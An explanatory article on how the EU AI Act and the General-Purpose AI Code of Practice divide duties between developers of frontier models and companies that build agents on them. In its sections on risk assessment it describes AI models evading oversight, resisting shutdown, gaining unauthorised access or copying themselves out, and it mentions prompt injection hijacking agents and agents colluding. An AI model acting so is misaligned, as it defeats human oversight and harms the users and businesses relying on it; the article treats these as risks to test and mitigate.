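# How the EU AI Act divides obligations between model providers and agent providers

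## Models, systems and their providers in the AI Act

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages until 2028. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, which are working products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applications, and it imposes heavier duties on riskier uses. A separate chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, which are large trained models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, that many different products share. Lawmakers wrote the two sets of rules with different companies in mind, but one company can easily be subject to both.

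An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It is usually built around a general-purpose model, with added software, called scaffolding, that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to act. The company that trained the model may sell the finished agent, and so may a company that only rents the model.

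Suppose two companies sell European businesses nearly identical agents that browse the web and write code. One company developed the model inside its agent. The other is a start-up that rents the same model through an application programming interface (API), which lets its software send requests to the developer's servers. The start-up wrote its own scaffolding, which gives the model the same tools. A retailer in Lyon could ask either agent to find out why customers abandon its checkout page, and the agent would open the site, read the code, try a fix, run the tests and try again. The retailer would hardly notice a difference between the two. Whether the sellers have the same obligations under the Act depends first on how the Act defines a model, a system and a provider.

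### Models, and the ones with systemic risk

The wording of the AI Act in force is the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces its opening chapter word for word. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the latest amendments. In Article 3, which lists the definitions, it changed only the entries on safety components and company sizes. The definitions of a model, a system and a provider have not changed since 2024.

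Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition applies however the developer releases the model, whether as a download or through a paid API. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

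Some of these models carry "systemic risk", and their providers have considerably more obligations. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk tied to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

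Because capability is hard to measure, the Act uses training computation as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A chip that performs a thousand trillion of them a second would need about 317 years to reach that total. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the total includes not only the first long training run but also synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work meant to make the model more capable before deployment. On that reading, the computation a developer uses to teach a model to use a browser also counts. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technology makes it out of date, but the July 2026 text keeps the original figure.

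Article 51(1)(b) also lets the Commission place a model under the threshold in the category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission may do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, and Recital 111 gives examples, including the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to.

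The last two criteria matter for agents, but they fit a little awkwardly with the rest of the scheme. Unlike training compute, access to a browser depends partly on the software around the model, which may belong to somebody else. Recital 111 does not settle whether tools that a customer attaches count towards the designation of the developer's model. The question makes little practical difference for a frontier model, since its training will normally have passed 10^25 FLOP. It could matter for a model trained with less compute that works unusually well as an agent.

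### Systems, and the companies around them

Article 3(1) defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. An agent that edits the code of a live website easily meets this definition. Article 3(66) defines a narrower category, the general-purpose AI system, as a system that is based on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes. The browsing and coding agent probably qualifies, but this makes little difference to its provider's obligations because the Act has no separate chapter of duties for such systems.

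Article 3(3) defines "provider" the same way for models and systems. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether free or for money. A system provider may instead put the system into service, which Article 3(11) defines as supplying it for first use directly to the user or for the supplier's own use. A bank that builds an agent only for its own staff is therefore a system provider, even though it doesn't sell the agent.

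Article 3(68) defines a "downstream provider" as any provider of a system that integrates an AI model, including a provider that made the model itself. This term is the most likely to mislead, because it ordinarily means a customer further down the supply chain. Both sellers of the browsing and coding agent are downstream providers. The developer is also a model provider, but the start-up is not, as long as it doesn't modify the rented model.

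The retailer in Lyon is a deployer, which Article 3(4) defines as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority. People who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. Article 2(1) covers providers who place systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are established, so it applies equally to a developer in San Francisco and a start-up in Berlin.

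### Why an agent usually falls under both sets of rules

Recital 97 links the Act's rules on models to its rules on systems. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but do not create duties on their own. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. Scaffolding that supplies tools, memory and a loop easily meets this low threshold.

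According to the recital, the rules for general-purpose models continue to apply when a model forms part of a system. So the model inside the start-up's agent is still regulated, and the developer who placed it on the market still has the duties of a model provider.

Under Recital 97, when a provider integrates its own model into its own system and makes that system available, the model counts as "placed on the market", and the model duties apply in addition to those for systems. A developer therefore does not avoid the model duties by selling only the finished agent and never offering the model by itself. The recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exception is of little use to a frontier developer, because under the same recital models with systemic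 risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

The European Commission applies this reasoning to agents in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help desk for the Act. It says an agent must at least be able to take in and process input from its environment and carry out actions that may affect that environment, for instance by issuing function calls (structured requests to other software). Agents are not a separate legal category. The Commission considers that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is also an AI system, since it will usually have some form of interface, in which case the rules for both apply.

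The European Commission explains that it cannot be more exact than "typically" because the term "agent" has no legal definition and people use it for different kinds of artefact. A trading program trained for a single task might count as an agent without containing a general-purpose model, and only the rules for AI systems would then cover it. The Commission also calls its regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary at this stage". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is still monitoring developments and has issued a call for tenders that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents.

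A help-desk answer is not binding law, and the Commission could revise it. For a product like the browsing and coding agent, the basic conclusion still looks safe because it follows from two very broad definitions and an explicit recital. It is less clear where the model stops and the system begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reviews existing definitions and proposes its own, partly because regimes like the AI Act give model providers and system providers distinct obligations. It argues that terms from classical agent architectures and early machine learning fit today's large language models poorly. For example, a developer's API may come with default instructions, output filters, or a browser that runs on the developer's own servers. The one example of a user interface does little to settle whether these are part of the model or already the beginnings of a system.

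The Digital Omnibus introduced the word "agentic" into the Act through a new Annex XIV, which lists codes for notified bodies, the organisations that test certain high-risk systems before sale. "Agentic AI" is listed under emerging technologies that no other code covers, while generative systems built on general-purpose models have their own code. The codes classify the competences of notified bodies and place no new duties on the providers of agents.

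### The two sets of rules

Chapter V contains the duties for models. The main provisions for systems are the bans in Article 5, the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III and the transparency duties in Article 50. The table draws on the articles in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* and the summaries in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

| Rules | What they cover | Who must comply | What they demand | Apply from |
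|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter V, Article 53 | General-purpose AI models | Model providers | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |
| Chapter V, Article 55 | Models with systemic risk | Model providers | Test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 2 August 2025 |
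| Article 5 | All AI systems | Providers and deployers | Stay clear of banned practices such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025; newest bans 2 December 2026 |
| Article 50 | Systems that interact with people or generate content | Providers and deployers | Tell people they are dealing with AI, mark synthetic content | 2 August 2026 |
| Chapter III | High-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Manage risks, govern data, document the system, ensure human oversight and accuracy | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

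Chapter V places no duties on the start-up, but it gives the start-up a legal claim to information about the model. Article 53(1)(b) obliges the developer to give information and documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their systems, subject to protection for trade secrets. The developer's own product team can presumably get more information than this by asking colleagues.

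Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from the model's development, placing on the market or use. It does not limit "use" to the developer's own products. If thousands of businesses run the model inside the start-up's agent, the developer must also consider the resulting systemic risks, even though someone else wrote the scaffolding. The article is brief and does not mention agents or scaffolding. The detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which developers can rely on to show that they comply.

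The two sellers start with the same obligations for their systems. Article 5, which prohibits certain practices, binds both. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine of these practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. For agents, the Commission singles out harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and notes that compliance may require safeguards in the agent's design. Article 50 also binds both sellers if their agents interact with people or generate content, and Article 4 gives both a mild duty to support the AI literacy of their staff. Chapter III is the most demanding part, but it applies only to uses and products that the Act treats as high-risk, such as recruitment, and fixing a checkout page is not an obvious candidate.

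### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

Guides to the Act from before the summer of 2026 usually give the wrong date for the high-risk rules. Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changing that date as part of a wider package, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council followed on 29 June. The Omnibus is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

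The European Union said it delayed the high-risk duties mainly because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities that would supervise them. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for systems tied to regulated products under Annex I. The Omnibus also settled which agents the AI Office supervises and which fall to national authorities, and this depends partly on whether the seller made the model.

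The transitional rule in Article 111(2) may prove important for agents. A high-risk system lawfully on the market before its deadline is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The rule suits products whose design stays the same for years, but sellers of agents usually swap in new models and add tools every few months. Article 111(2) does not specify whether a new model inside the same agent is a significant change.

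The transparency duties in Article 50 apply from 2 August 2026, as originally planned, but providers with systems on the market by then have until 2 December 2026 to start marking synthetic content.

The Omnibus did not change the timetable for models. Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but the article on fines for model providers took effect a year later, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Stieffatre reported in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* that models already on sale before 2 August 2025 have until 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties for the most advanced models began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

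In December 2026, the developer of the browsing and coding agent has all the model duties, and the Commission can enforce them. For the agent as a product, the developer and the start-up must both comply with the bans and the rules on transparency and staff literacy, but not yet with the high-risk chapter. Most of the Act's current requirements for testing an agent's capabilities or guarding against its misuse therefore come from Article 55. The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and are using it to meet those duties.

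## What the Code of Practice asks of model providers about agents

The AI Act's *Article 55* sets out four duties. The first requires the provider to evaluate the model using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The other three concern systemic risks, serious incidents and cybersecurity, including the security of the model's physical infrastructure. Eduverse's consolidated text shows that the Digital Omnibus did not change any of the four.

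The developer of the browsing and coding agent will find it hard to decide how much of its customers' behaviour to take into account. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) gives the most detailed guidance. It is one of three chapters in the Code, which 13 independent experts wrote with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Safety and Security Chapter has ten commitments, each with numbered measures, and four appendices, which mostly list risks and set standards for testing and security.

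### What signing the Code gives a provider

Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator must treat it as compliant, to the extent that the standard covers its obligations, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

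Under Article 55(2), complying with harmonised standards gives a provider a presumption of conformity, but complying with a code does not. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) states that complying with the Code does provide this presumption, which conflicts with the article's wording. According to the Code's own objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

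Signatories get a weaker but still useful benefit. On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for* (2025). A provider that follows the Code is therefore using a method the Commission has accepted in principle, and it knows roughly which tests and documents the AI Office will ask about. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission also promises signatories increased trust. A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting them. Breaking one of the Code's measures is not in itself a breach of the Act, but a signatory that does so loses the proof it meant to rely on.

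Under a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission could previously strengthen a code of practice by approving it through an implementing act to give it "general validity" within the Union. The Digital Omnibus removed this power when it replaced the relevant paragraph of Article 56. In the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result.

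As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Several of the 21 are small companies that probably have no model with systemic risk. They may still sign the Safety and Security Chapter, but the list does not show which of them did. Meta is not on the list. It announced in 2025 that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The start-up in the example has no reason to sign because it does not provide a model.

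### A chapter about models that has to consider systems

Recital (b) limits the Chapter to providers of models with systemic risk and expressly excludes AI systems. But the Chapter can still affect agents. In the same recital, signatories recognise that their risk assessment and mitigation should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture, other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing resources available while it runs. The recital includes these because they alter the model's effects, for example by making its safeguards more or less effective.

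So the Chapter does not require the start-up to test its scaffolding, nor does it require the developer to certify the start-up's product. But the developer can easily foresee that customers will let its model run code, so it can't assess the model as if it only wrote text in a chat window.

Two definitions in the glossary support this. Samwald and colleagues define the "use" of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors". They also treat versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model. When a provider assesses systemic risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few safeguards and those in wide use. The glossary does not specify who has to provide the access to tools, so it is unclear whether a customer's own tools create a new "version".

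The assessment is a cycle. Before placing a model on the market, the provider identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It then describes all this in a Model Report for the AI Office. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, which may be based on training compute, user access or the model's "affordances" (circumstances such as the tools the model can use). The provisions that matter for agents are spread across this cycle, and some are much more binding than others.

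### The four risks every provider must assess

Appendix 1.4 names four risks that a signatory must identify for every model the Chapter covers:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making the weapons much easier to develop.
- **Loss of control:** humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by automating the search for vulnerabilities.
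- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each risk, the provider writes scenarios, runs evaluations, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It also defines measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. These steps are the same whoever sells the product. A cyber offence scenario can involve either the start-up's agent or the developer's own. Both agents write and execute code, so a serious assessment would probably include something like them.

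The provider must also look for risks beyond these four, guided by examples such as major accidents and threats to privacy or economic security. Such a risk counts as systemic only if it meets the Act's definition.

That definition excludes most of the risks a business worries about when it buys an agent. If the agent deletes the Lyon retailer's order database, the loss harms the retailer but has no noticeable effect on the EU market. The developer might have to treat the same failure differently if it came from a tendency in the model that could affect a hundred thousand shops at once. Article 55 therefore gives the developer no general duty to make sure that agents built on its model, including its own, work well.

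### Autonomy, planning, tools and oversight

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk. The European Commission singles out five of them in its help-desk answer on agents.

Two of the model capabilities listed in Appendix 1.3.1 of the Code are relevant to agents. Point 5 covers the ability to operate autonomously, and point 7 covers long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising. The provider must consider both when identifying the risks its model poses, and must evaluate them where relevant. The appendix doesn't set a limit on autonomy or require the provider to reduce it.

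These are properties of the model, so the assessment is relevant to every agent that contains it. If the model can pursue a goal sensibly for eight hours, the start-up gets that ability when it uses the model through the API. Scaffolding can also extend the model's abilities. A model that loses track of a long task may do much better when its software stores notes and repeats the plan to it, so testing the model alone could easily understate what customers will get. Point 13 of the same appendix, which the help-desk answer leaves out, covers the ability to use tools, including "computer use", where a model operates software through its screens and menus.

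The other three are in Appendix 1.3.3, which deals with the model's circumstances. Point 1 is access to tools, including other AI models, computing power or physical systems. Point 4 is the level of human oversight, and point 12 is interaction with other AI models and systems. The developer controls most of this for its own agent. For example, it decides whether the agent must ask before changing a live website. The start-up makes that decision for its agent, and the developer may not know what it chose.

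The appendix does not restrict these points to circumstances that the provider controls. Point 8 of the same list refers to the number of people using an AI system that contains the model, without specifying who provides that system. A provider that considered only its own carefully designed product, with its approval steps, would leave out much of what the list covers.

Still, the list requires fairly little of providers. It describes "potential" sources of risk, so a provider meets the requirements in this part of the Chapter if it considers weak human oversight and concludes, with reasons, that such oversight creates no systemic risk. Any practical effect the list has comes from the evaluations and safeguards that follow.

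### Safeguards, including the one that names agents

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are appropriate and robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). It gives eight examples, the seventh of which is techniques for "safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as model identifications, specialised communication protocols and incident monitoring tools. An identification might let a website or another company's agent identify the model it is dealing with.

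Point 7 is only an example, so a model provider can ignore it and still comply if its other safeguards are good enough. It would also be hard for a model provider to achieve alone, because an identification is useful only if the start-up's scaffolding passes it on and the website can read it. The model provider could require the start-up to pass it on in its API contract, and recital (e) recognises the importance of cooperating with downstream providers, but the Chapter can't oblige the start-up to agree.

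The other examples show that where a provider puts a safeguard determines which agents it covers. If the developer trains the model to refuse requests for malware, the refusals carry over to the start-up's agent. A filter on the developer's servers covers both agents too. But an approval button in the developer's own product doesn't protect the start-up's customers. Measure 5.1 requires the provider to take its "release and distribution strategy" into account, so a developer that sells access to its model needs safeguards that still work when another company builds the interface.

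The cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d) has much less to do with agents. Commitment 6 implements it, mainly by requiring providers to protect the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, from theft or unauthorised release. They must guard against outside attackers as capable as a team of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also guard against insiders, including an AI model trying to copy itself out of the company's systems. A provider is exempt if its model is less capable than one that anyone can download.

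This does little to protect the retailer. If a web page contains hidden instructions and the start-up's agent follows them (an attack known as prompt injection), the attacker might get the retailer's passwords even though the developer's parameters stay safe. Measure 5.1 would require the developer to deal with prompt injection if such attacks could contribute to a systemic risk, for instance by letting one attacker take over thousands of agents. But Commitment 6 does not require it to secure the start-up's product, or the developer's own agent as a product.

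### How closely tests must match customers' agents

Appendix 3.2, the most important provision for agents, requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, for example by adapting the scaffolding, the tools and the computing time. Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do so that tests do not underestimate it. A model may fail a hacking exercise when it can only write text, then succeed once it can run commands, read the error messages and try again.

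At a minimum, the appendix requires the provider to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under test. The provider must also match the model's "expected use context", for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access. To work out that context, it looks at integrations "planned or considered for the model", and at current integrations of similar models if it knows about them and "cannot exclude a similar use" of its own model.

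The phrase "planned or considered" in Appendix 3.2 does not specify by whom, so its wording is not limited to what the provider plans or knows about. If it covered only the developer's own product plans, the developer could ignore the start-up's agent even after the start-up had described it in detail to the sales team. The definition of "use", which includes other actors, suggests a broader reading. So does recital (i), under which signatories should interpret the Chapter in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different part of the Chapter by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose. Applied to Appendix 3.2, the same methods favour counting customers' plans, at least those the developer has heard about.

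The rule on similar models may cover even more. The glossary defines a "similar model" as one that the signatory assumes, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. That can include a competitor's model. If businesses are openly letting a competitor's model administer their cloud accounts, the signatory presumably has to test its own model with comparable access, even if none of its customers has tried this yet.

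Forbidding such use in the terms of service seems a weak basis for a developer to claim it has excluded that use, because customers can ignore the terms and the developer may not find out. A technical limit in the API would be more convincing, but a developer that lets anyone download its model can exclude almost no uses.

The requirement about misuse applies regardless of which integrations the developer knows about, because criminals don't tell the developer what scaffolding they use. If a cyber scenario involves skilled attackers, the developer has to test with the sort of agent they could build, even if its legitimate customers build only simple products.

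The duty has limits. Appendix 3.2 does not require the provider to survey its customers or inspect their code. Measure 10.1 requires a detailed description of how the model is integrated into AI systems, but only as far as the provider is aware. Measure 7.3 does require the Model Report to explain the provider's uncertainties and assumptions about how others would use and integrate the model.

The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" in recital (b) could matter here. A company can often foresee an integration it has never seen, so the recital is broader than a test based on knowledge. But it is a recital, and the appendix has more precise wording. Together, they suggest that a provider cannot defend itself by avoiding information about how customers commonly use its model, but that it need not anticipate every strange combination of tools. Many cases fall between those two positions.

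### Monitoring after the model is on sale

Measure 3.5 requires providers to keep monitoring a model after release. They must gather information about its capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects so they can judge whether a systemic risk could have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update.

Monitoring is stricter for the developer's own agents. If a signatory provides or deploys AI systems that contain its own model, it must monitor the model as part of those systems. For the browsing and coding agent, the developer must monitor how the model behaves with that agent's browser, memory and permissions. Because the rule covers systems a signatory "deploys", it also applies to those the developer only uses itself, such as coding agents for its own engineers.

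The Chapter has no equivalent rule for the start-up's agent. The general duty still applies, because the model's effects include what it does inside that agent, but the model provider has much more freedom in how it learns about those effects. Measure 3.5 lists eleven example methods, which the provider has to take into account but doesn't have to use in full. They include user feedback, bug bounties, watching public forums and software repositories, privacy-preserving logging, and collecting information about customers who break the usage rules.

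In practice the gap may be smaller than the wording suggests, at least for models accessed through an API. At each step, the start-up's agent sends the developer's servers a request, which usually includes the available tools and the results of earlier actions. The developer could learn a lot from that traffic, subject to privacy law and its contracts. It might not see whether an employee in Lyon approved a change, or what happened to the website afterwards. If customers downloaded the model and ran it on their own machines, the developer would see none of this.

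The AI Office seems to favour analysing how people use a model. It told signatories in July 2026 that such analysis can support monitoring and complement tests before release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). CADE's account does not mention any distinction between use through the developer's own products and use through its customers' products.

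Measure 3.5 also requires the provider to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This access must include the models' written reasoning where available. The provider is exempt if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one that has passed assessment. An evaluator with this access could build and study an agent much like the start-up's without the start-up's cooperation.

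### When customers use stronger tools than the developer

Suppose the developer's own agent works in an isolated browser, stops after an hour and asks the retailer to approve every change to the live site. The developer knows from support requests and API traffic that the start-up and several other customers give the same model more freedom. Their agents have a full command line and the passwords to cloud accounts, and act without approval. Some customers run fifty copies at once for several days. The developer is about to release a successor model.

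The developer knows that customers already use the stronger set-up with a similar model, and it has no good reason to think they will stop. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires it to test the new model with equivalent tools and scaffolding. Testing only in its own, more restricted product isn't enough. The tools and scaffolding don't have to be identical, so the developer doesn't need the start-up's code. It could build a test agent with a command line and passwords to a simulated cloud, then run many copies for a long time without any approvals.

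For cyber offence, the tests would show whether these agents can find vulnerabilities, write working attacks and move through the simulated network. The developer must also test agents as strong as those capable attackers could build, which may be stronger than these. For loss of control, the developer would check whether the model evades oversight during long unsupervised runs, resists being stopped or gains access that nobody gave it. The developer must run similar checks for the other two specified risks, which tools and scale may affect differently.

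The provider must then test its safeguards in the same conditions. Under Appendix 3.3, the more a decision to release relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must examine it. The provider cannot use the approval button to support a conclusion about agents that don't have one. Independent external evaluators must also run tests, unless the new model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one or the provider cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early. The Chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

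If the results are unacceptable, Measure 4.2 prevents the developer from going ahead until it has fixed the problem. The developer could withhold the model, add safeguards, or restrict access through licences and usage rules. It might, for example, limit the number of parallel sessions or allow unsupervised command-line use only for vetted customers. The code places no duties on the start-up, but the developer's response can still determine what the start-up is able to sell. The developer does not have to test how well the start-up's agent repairs checkout pages.

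If the provider discovers the stronger set-ups only after release, it may have to update its Model Report. Measure 7.6 requires an update when there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risks. Its examples include access to additional tools and changes in how others integrate the model. The provider should finish the update within a reasonable time after becoming aware of the grounds.

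But if the trigger is a deliberate change to the model, the provider must finish a full assessment before it puts the change on the market. Since the glossary counts versions with different tools as versions of the model, adding a command line to the developer's own agent could be such a change. The developer might then have to complete the assessment before shipping the upgrade. The start-up could release the same upgrade immediately, and the developer would have to update its report only after learning of the release. A developer could argue that a new product feature isn't a change to the model, and the Chapter doesn't clearly settle the point.

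### Open questions for the AI Office

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) argues that the obligations of providers of models with systemic risk remain vague for agents. It calls on the AI Office to clarify what a risk assessment must cover when a provider considers "foreseeable" integrations. Appendix 3.2 gives a reasonable answer for integrations the provider knows about, but it does not specify how hard the provider must look for others, such as whether a provider with an API should routinely search its traffic for new kinds of tools.

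Better guidance would solve only part of the problem. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out in their longer article, a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when the model is used in a particular agent, with its own tools and environment. They conclude that risk management has to continue during deployment. This makes post-market monitoring more important for model providers, but it is also where they can see the least of their customers' agents.

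Gardhouse and Oueslati also ask what would count as adequate mitigation of loss of control for an agent. The Chapter requires risk tiers, a safety margin and appropriate safeguards, but a provider could put all of these in place and still not know what would satisfy the AI Office. The most concrete measures, in Appendix 4.4, include isolated environments to stop a model from copying itself out. They protect the provider's own infrastructure, but the start-up's agent acts elsewhere. The developer could block the start-up's API key, which would cut the agent off from further instructions from the model, but any program the agent had already started on the retailer's server would keep running.

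Gardhouse and Oueslati's remaining question concerns harms that arise only from interactions between agents, when no single output is harmful. For example, several agents might each do an innocent-looking part of a cyberattack, or purchasing agents from different companies might react to one another until prices become absurd. The Chapter lists collusion and mis-coordination with other AI systems among the tendencies that providers should consider, and Measure 5.1 suggests communication protocols for agents. But according to Gardhouse and Oueslati, the Chapter gives no guidance on mitigation at the level of the interaction and leaves open whether model providers are responsible for such harms at all. When the agents run on models from two developers, each developer can usually examine only its own model's side of the exchange.

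## An agent sold by the company that made the model

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is a close real-life match for the developer's version of the browsing and coding agent. OpenAI trains the GPT models inside it, writes the scaffolding and sells the product under its own name. Anthropic does the same with Claude Code. OpenAI released its latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both in Codex and through its API on 17 November 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). A start-up could therefore build a rival to Codex on the same model from that day, paying $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $40 per million output tokens for Astra.

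### Model duties and system duties in one company

OpenAI is the provider of both the GPT-6.2 models and Codex, so it has both sets of duties. Under recital 97, a model inside its maker's own product counts as placed on the market. That rule makes little difference here, because OpenAI also places GPT-6.2 on the market by selling access through the API.

The rule matters more if the developer in the running example trains a version of its model for browsing and offers it only inside its own agent. The start-up could never rent that version, but the developer would still have to assess it, document it and keep it secure.

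The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the recital's exception for internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. This implies that the model duties already apply if engineers in a developer's Paris office use an unreleased frontier model in an internal coding agent. The developer would also be putting a system into service, since that term includes own use. The developer could reply that a recital can't create duties, and that the Act defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". Letting its own engineers use a model doesn't obviously fit that definition. The question matters because developers often use models internally before release, when a model might also escape from a test environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on internal deployment.

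### The duties that the agent adds

OpenAI would still have a model provider's duties if it stopped selling Codex. Selling the agent currently adds a fairly small burden, compared with a company that sells the same model and no agent.

As the provider of Codex, OpenAI is subject to the Act's bans and its transparency duties for AI systems. The high-risk chapter would also apply from December 2027 if OpenAI intended Codex for a use the Act lists as high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents into nine categories and lists the laws that apply to each. For coding agents, it lists Article 50 of the AI Act. It adds the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices, if the agent's code ends up in such products.

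None of these triggers depends on who trained the model. Nannini and colleagues argue that the rules that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the outside actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. They advise providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The developer and the start-up would write nearly the same inventory for the retailer in Lyon.

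In practice, the same duty may still be much harder for one of the two sellers to meet. The newest ban in Article 5, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider can break it without intending any such output, if the output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

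This could affect both sellers if their agents also edited the retailer's product photos. Recital 12 of the Digital Omnibus, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, adding guardrails to prompts and filtering the output. The developer can use all of them. The start-up can write careful instructions and filter images, but it can't clean the data for a model it only rents. The recital calls for measures reasonable for the specific system, so a regulator might count the model's built-in refusals among the start-up's safeguards. The start-up would still depend on the developer to keep them working.

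The Code adds one more duty for a signatory's own agent, which is to monitor the model as part of that product.

### A new agent on an old model

Launching a new agent long after assessing the model inside it doesn't automatically require a developer to update its Model Report. But the Code gives new tools and integrations as examples of reasons for an update, so the developer should at least check whether one is needed.

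The check will often be short. If the developer always meant to sell a browsing and coding agent, it should have tested the model with a browser and a command line before release. It can then record why those results still cover the new product.

The developer needs new tests if it assessed the model for use in a chat window and a year later gives it a command line and the passwords to a customer's cloud account. The old tests can't show what the model would do with that access. The developer should probably finish the new ones before the launch, as it should for any deliberate change to the model. The argument that a new product doesn't change the model is weaker here than for a small feature, because the new access lets the model do much more harm.

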